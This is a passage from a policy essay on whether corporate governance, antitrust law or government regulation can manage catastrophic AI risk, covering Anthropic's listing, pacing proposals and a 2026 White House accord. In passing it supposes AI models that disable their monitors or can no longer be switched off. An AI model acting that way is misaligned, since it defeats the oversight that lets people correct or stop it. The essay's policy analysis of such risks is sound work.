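The model has a single winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies sell powerful AI systems, and any of those systems could cause a disaster. If two companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19%. If one company cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%, even if that company loses customers and never recovers its lead. But if the other company gains those customers, grows faster and doubles its own risk to 20%, the total rises to about 21%.

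A careful company is therefore most useful when the danger comes from its own systems. If it prevents its chief executive from secretly retraining a model, it removes one way for a coup to happen, whatever its rivals do. But withholding a model that can help make a pathogen achieves much less if a rival releases a similar one the next month. The q in the formula for a decision's expected effect would then be close to zero.

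Competition seems to put pressure on the leading companies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell asked whether American companies would reconsider their safeguards as competition grows, including from open-weight Chinese models that will probably answer almost anything.

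On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Dario Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles per hour and can now go 200. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his suggestion that Anthropic drive at 90 and use the rest of its new speed to build the model properly. That is still faster than before, but a rival driving at 200 would close a 50-mile gap in about 27 minutes.

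Safety doesn't always slow a company down this much, and it can attract customers. A bank, for example, won't want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. The pauses of 2026 also suggest that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks and remain competitive, though they provide no evidence about a pause of two years.

### Tallarita's case for government

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that corporate governance can't handle catastrophic risks from AI, so governments must. Matteo Gatti's review of the article for Jotwell explains the reasoning.

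Tallarita thinks that profit will usually prevail when enough money is at stake, even in a company with an unusual structure. If a company's rules get in the way of profit, investors can hire its staff instead. Microsoft nearly did this when it offered jobs to Sam Altman and his colleagues, which would have been like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. And if lawyers managed to write rules that nobody could evade, investors would put their money into companies with looser rules.

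Tallarita's last reason is that people may lose control of the AI. No contract can cover every surprise, so the law normally gives someone, such as a company's board, the right to decide what happens when one occurs. A factory owner can use that right to switch off a machine that behaves strangely, but it is useless if people can no longer switch off the AI. He therefore wants "extraordinary legal controls" like those for nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

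The argument about hiring is the most convincing, because a law can bind Microsoft as well as OpenAI. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, engineers couldn't escape it by changing jobs within the country, though they could still move abroad. Ideally, Gatti would like an agreement between many countries, because AI affects the whole world.

The argument about control is weaker. A government can't switch off an uncontrollable AI either, so the argument is a reason to act early but gives little reason to prefer one actor over another. The prediction about investors also looks too strong. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its listing even though the buyers can't elect any director against the founders' wishes. But Tallarita could reply that these investors expect Anthropic to pursue profit anyway, and that a company with stricter rules would have raised much less.

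Tallarita does think corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase" before governments take over, according to Board Agenda. He proposes giving directors reasons to pursue the social goal, trying to make safety profitable, and choosing directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning they see the risks differently from the people who build AI. A company serious about its mission would also have to limit the power of both its investors and its executives.

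Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, interviewed Tallarita about Anthropic's prospectus. They discussed the company's structure as an experiment and asked what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The listing has mixed results on Tallarita's 2023 tests. Anthropic's structure limits the power of outside investors, but the founders' 50.1% of general votes strengthens its executives. The trustees include a former central banker and the head of a health charity, so they probably have more cognitive distance than OpenAI's 2023 board, which included many AI experts. Although the trustees don't benefit when Anthropic makes money, they also gain nothing by protecting its mission.

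### Why laws still need companies

Leaving safety to governments is difficult partly because laws take years to pass, while developers release new models every few months. Anthropic's founders created their trust when the law didn't yet limit AI companies much, as the company's lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. If the most dangerous decade comes before the laws, most of the important decisions could fall within Tallarita's transitional phase.

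Officials also depend on what companies tell them. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that “it’s really hard to know how well a company is governed” because companies have to publish so little. Laws on disclosure and audits can reduce this problem, but officials still can't see an odd test result until somebody reports it.

Even a strict law needs people inside the company to carry it out. If Congress required developers to stop training any model that disabled its monitors, news that a model had done so would still have to reach an executive willing to stop the run. A company with bad governance could break the law without its directors finding out.

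An essay in Fortune (2026) therefore proposes a "social business judgment standard". Courts already check whether directors took enough care before selling a company. Under this standard, courts would also check how carefully people inside a company made decisions about AI, and Congress would not have to decide what AI should do. But a company could follow a careful procedure and still release a catastrophic model, and boards are already good at producing minutes that show careful deliberation.

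These replies show that laws and corporate governance depend on each other, but they don't show that companies could manage without laws. Strine, who wants companies to reform themselves, still considers outside regulation essential.

### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

In the race model, two companies that slowed down together could both be safer without either falling behind, but competition law makes it risky for them to agree to do so.

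Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this conflict in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), focusing on European law. They considered forms of cooperation that AI researchers had proposed, including promises to help a rival, like the one in OpenAI's charter. They found that some could break competition law, but that companies could often reduce the risk by designing the arrangement carefully.

Suppose the two leading American developers agree to delay their next models by three months. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals plainly agree to restrict output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering its effects in detail. A good motive may not protect the developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that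 cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let rivals decide that competition itself is harmful.

The Sherman Act binds every company that does business in the United States. The Justice Department can seek prison sentences of up to ten years for executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses. In the European Union, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. But EU law exempts some agreements that improve products or technology, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. An agreement to share a test for pathogen risks would meet these conditions more easily than an agreement to delay.

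Developers have mostly cooperated where the legal risk is low. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Neither arrangement limits how fast a company may train models.

Antitrust law lets a company slow down alone, but that is when it is most likely to fall behind its rivals. Companies can legally slow down together if a regulation requires it. American law generally lets rivals lobby jointly for such a regulation, even if it reduces competition, and a company that obeys a compulsory waiting period hasn't made an agreement with anyone. Informal approval from officials isn't enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly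 approved.

### The pacing proposals

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His message set off a debate across the industry about the speed of AI development. Amodei responded with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperation between countries.

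The essay isn't binding. Of the steps in it, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. If either company broke its promise, critics could embarrass it but probably couldn't sue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's later prospectus as confirming that the company won't slow down on its own and that the other steps need the whole industry.

Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. The industry hasn't slowed down in any way outsiders can measure. The Los Angeles Times reports that METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

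At the listing, Amodei promised more broadly that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did. Eleven days later Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model, which showed that it will sometimes slow down alone. But Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough, and a delay of several weeks is much easier than one that lets a rival take the lead.

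### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All three are tools of corporate governance, so the government was largely asking the companies to govern themselves. None of the three limits how fast a company may train models.

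The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that has not signed has made no promise, and a signatory that chose a lenient auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes the company's comment after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place". In the race model, this is sound advice if the company in second place is reckless. But every company can believe its rivals are reckless, and if they all act on that belief, they will all go faster.

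Anthropic also plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which will contribute the same amount, to make more independent assessments of AI possible. This could help with a shortage of qualified auditors, though an auditor that depends on Anthropic's money may hesitate to criticise the company. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), which reports the plan, proposes compulsory audits modelled on the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and many listed companies to have an independent auditor check the result. Under the Act, executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. A similar rule for safety controls would make the accord's promise of an auditor much harder to ignore.

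### Companies' influence on the law

Governments decide what to leave to companies partly on the companies' advice. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill, which later leaked, that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

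On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Oliver Hart, one of the economists who coined "amoral drift", signed it, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Amodei had already answered some similar criticism by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including its support for California's SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both sides could be right, because a company can press for a weaker bill and then sincerely support the version that passes.

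A government could also take control of the company. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) points out that the US Constitution lets the government seize private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. He thinks the government might pay far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to list. It might argue, for example, that the special shares held by the founders and the trust are worth little because they carry no right to profits, even though their holders can together choose the board. Anthropic would dispute the price.

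Seizing the company would end the conflict between safety and shareholders' profits, but it would also give whoever ran the government direct control of some of the world's most powerful AI. If the danger is a coup by a head of state, a private company with independent directors might be safer. Like OpenAI's board in 2023, the government also couldn't force the engineers to stay, even if it bought every share.
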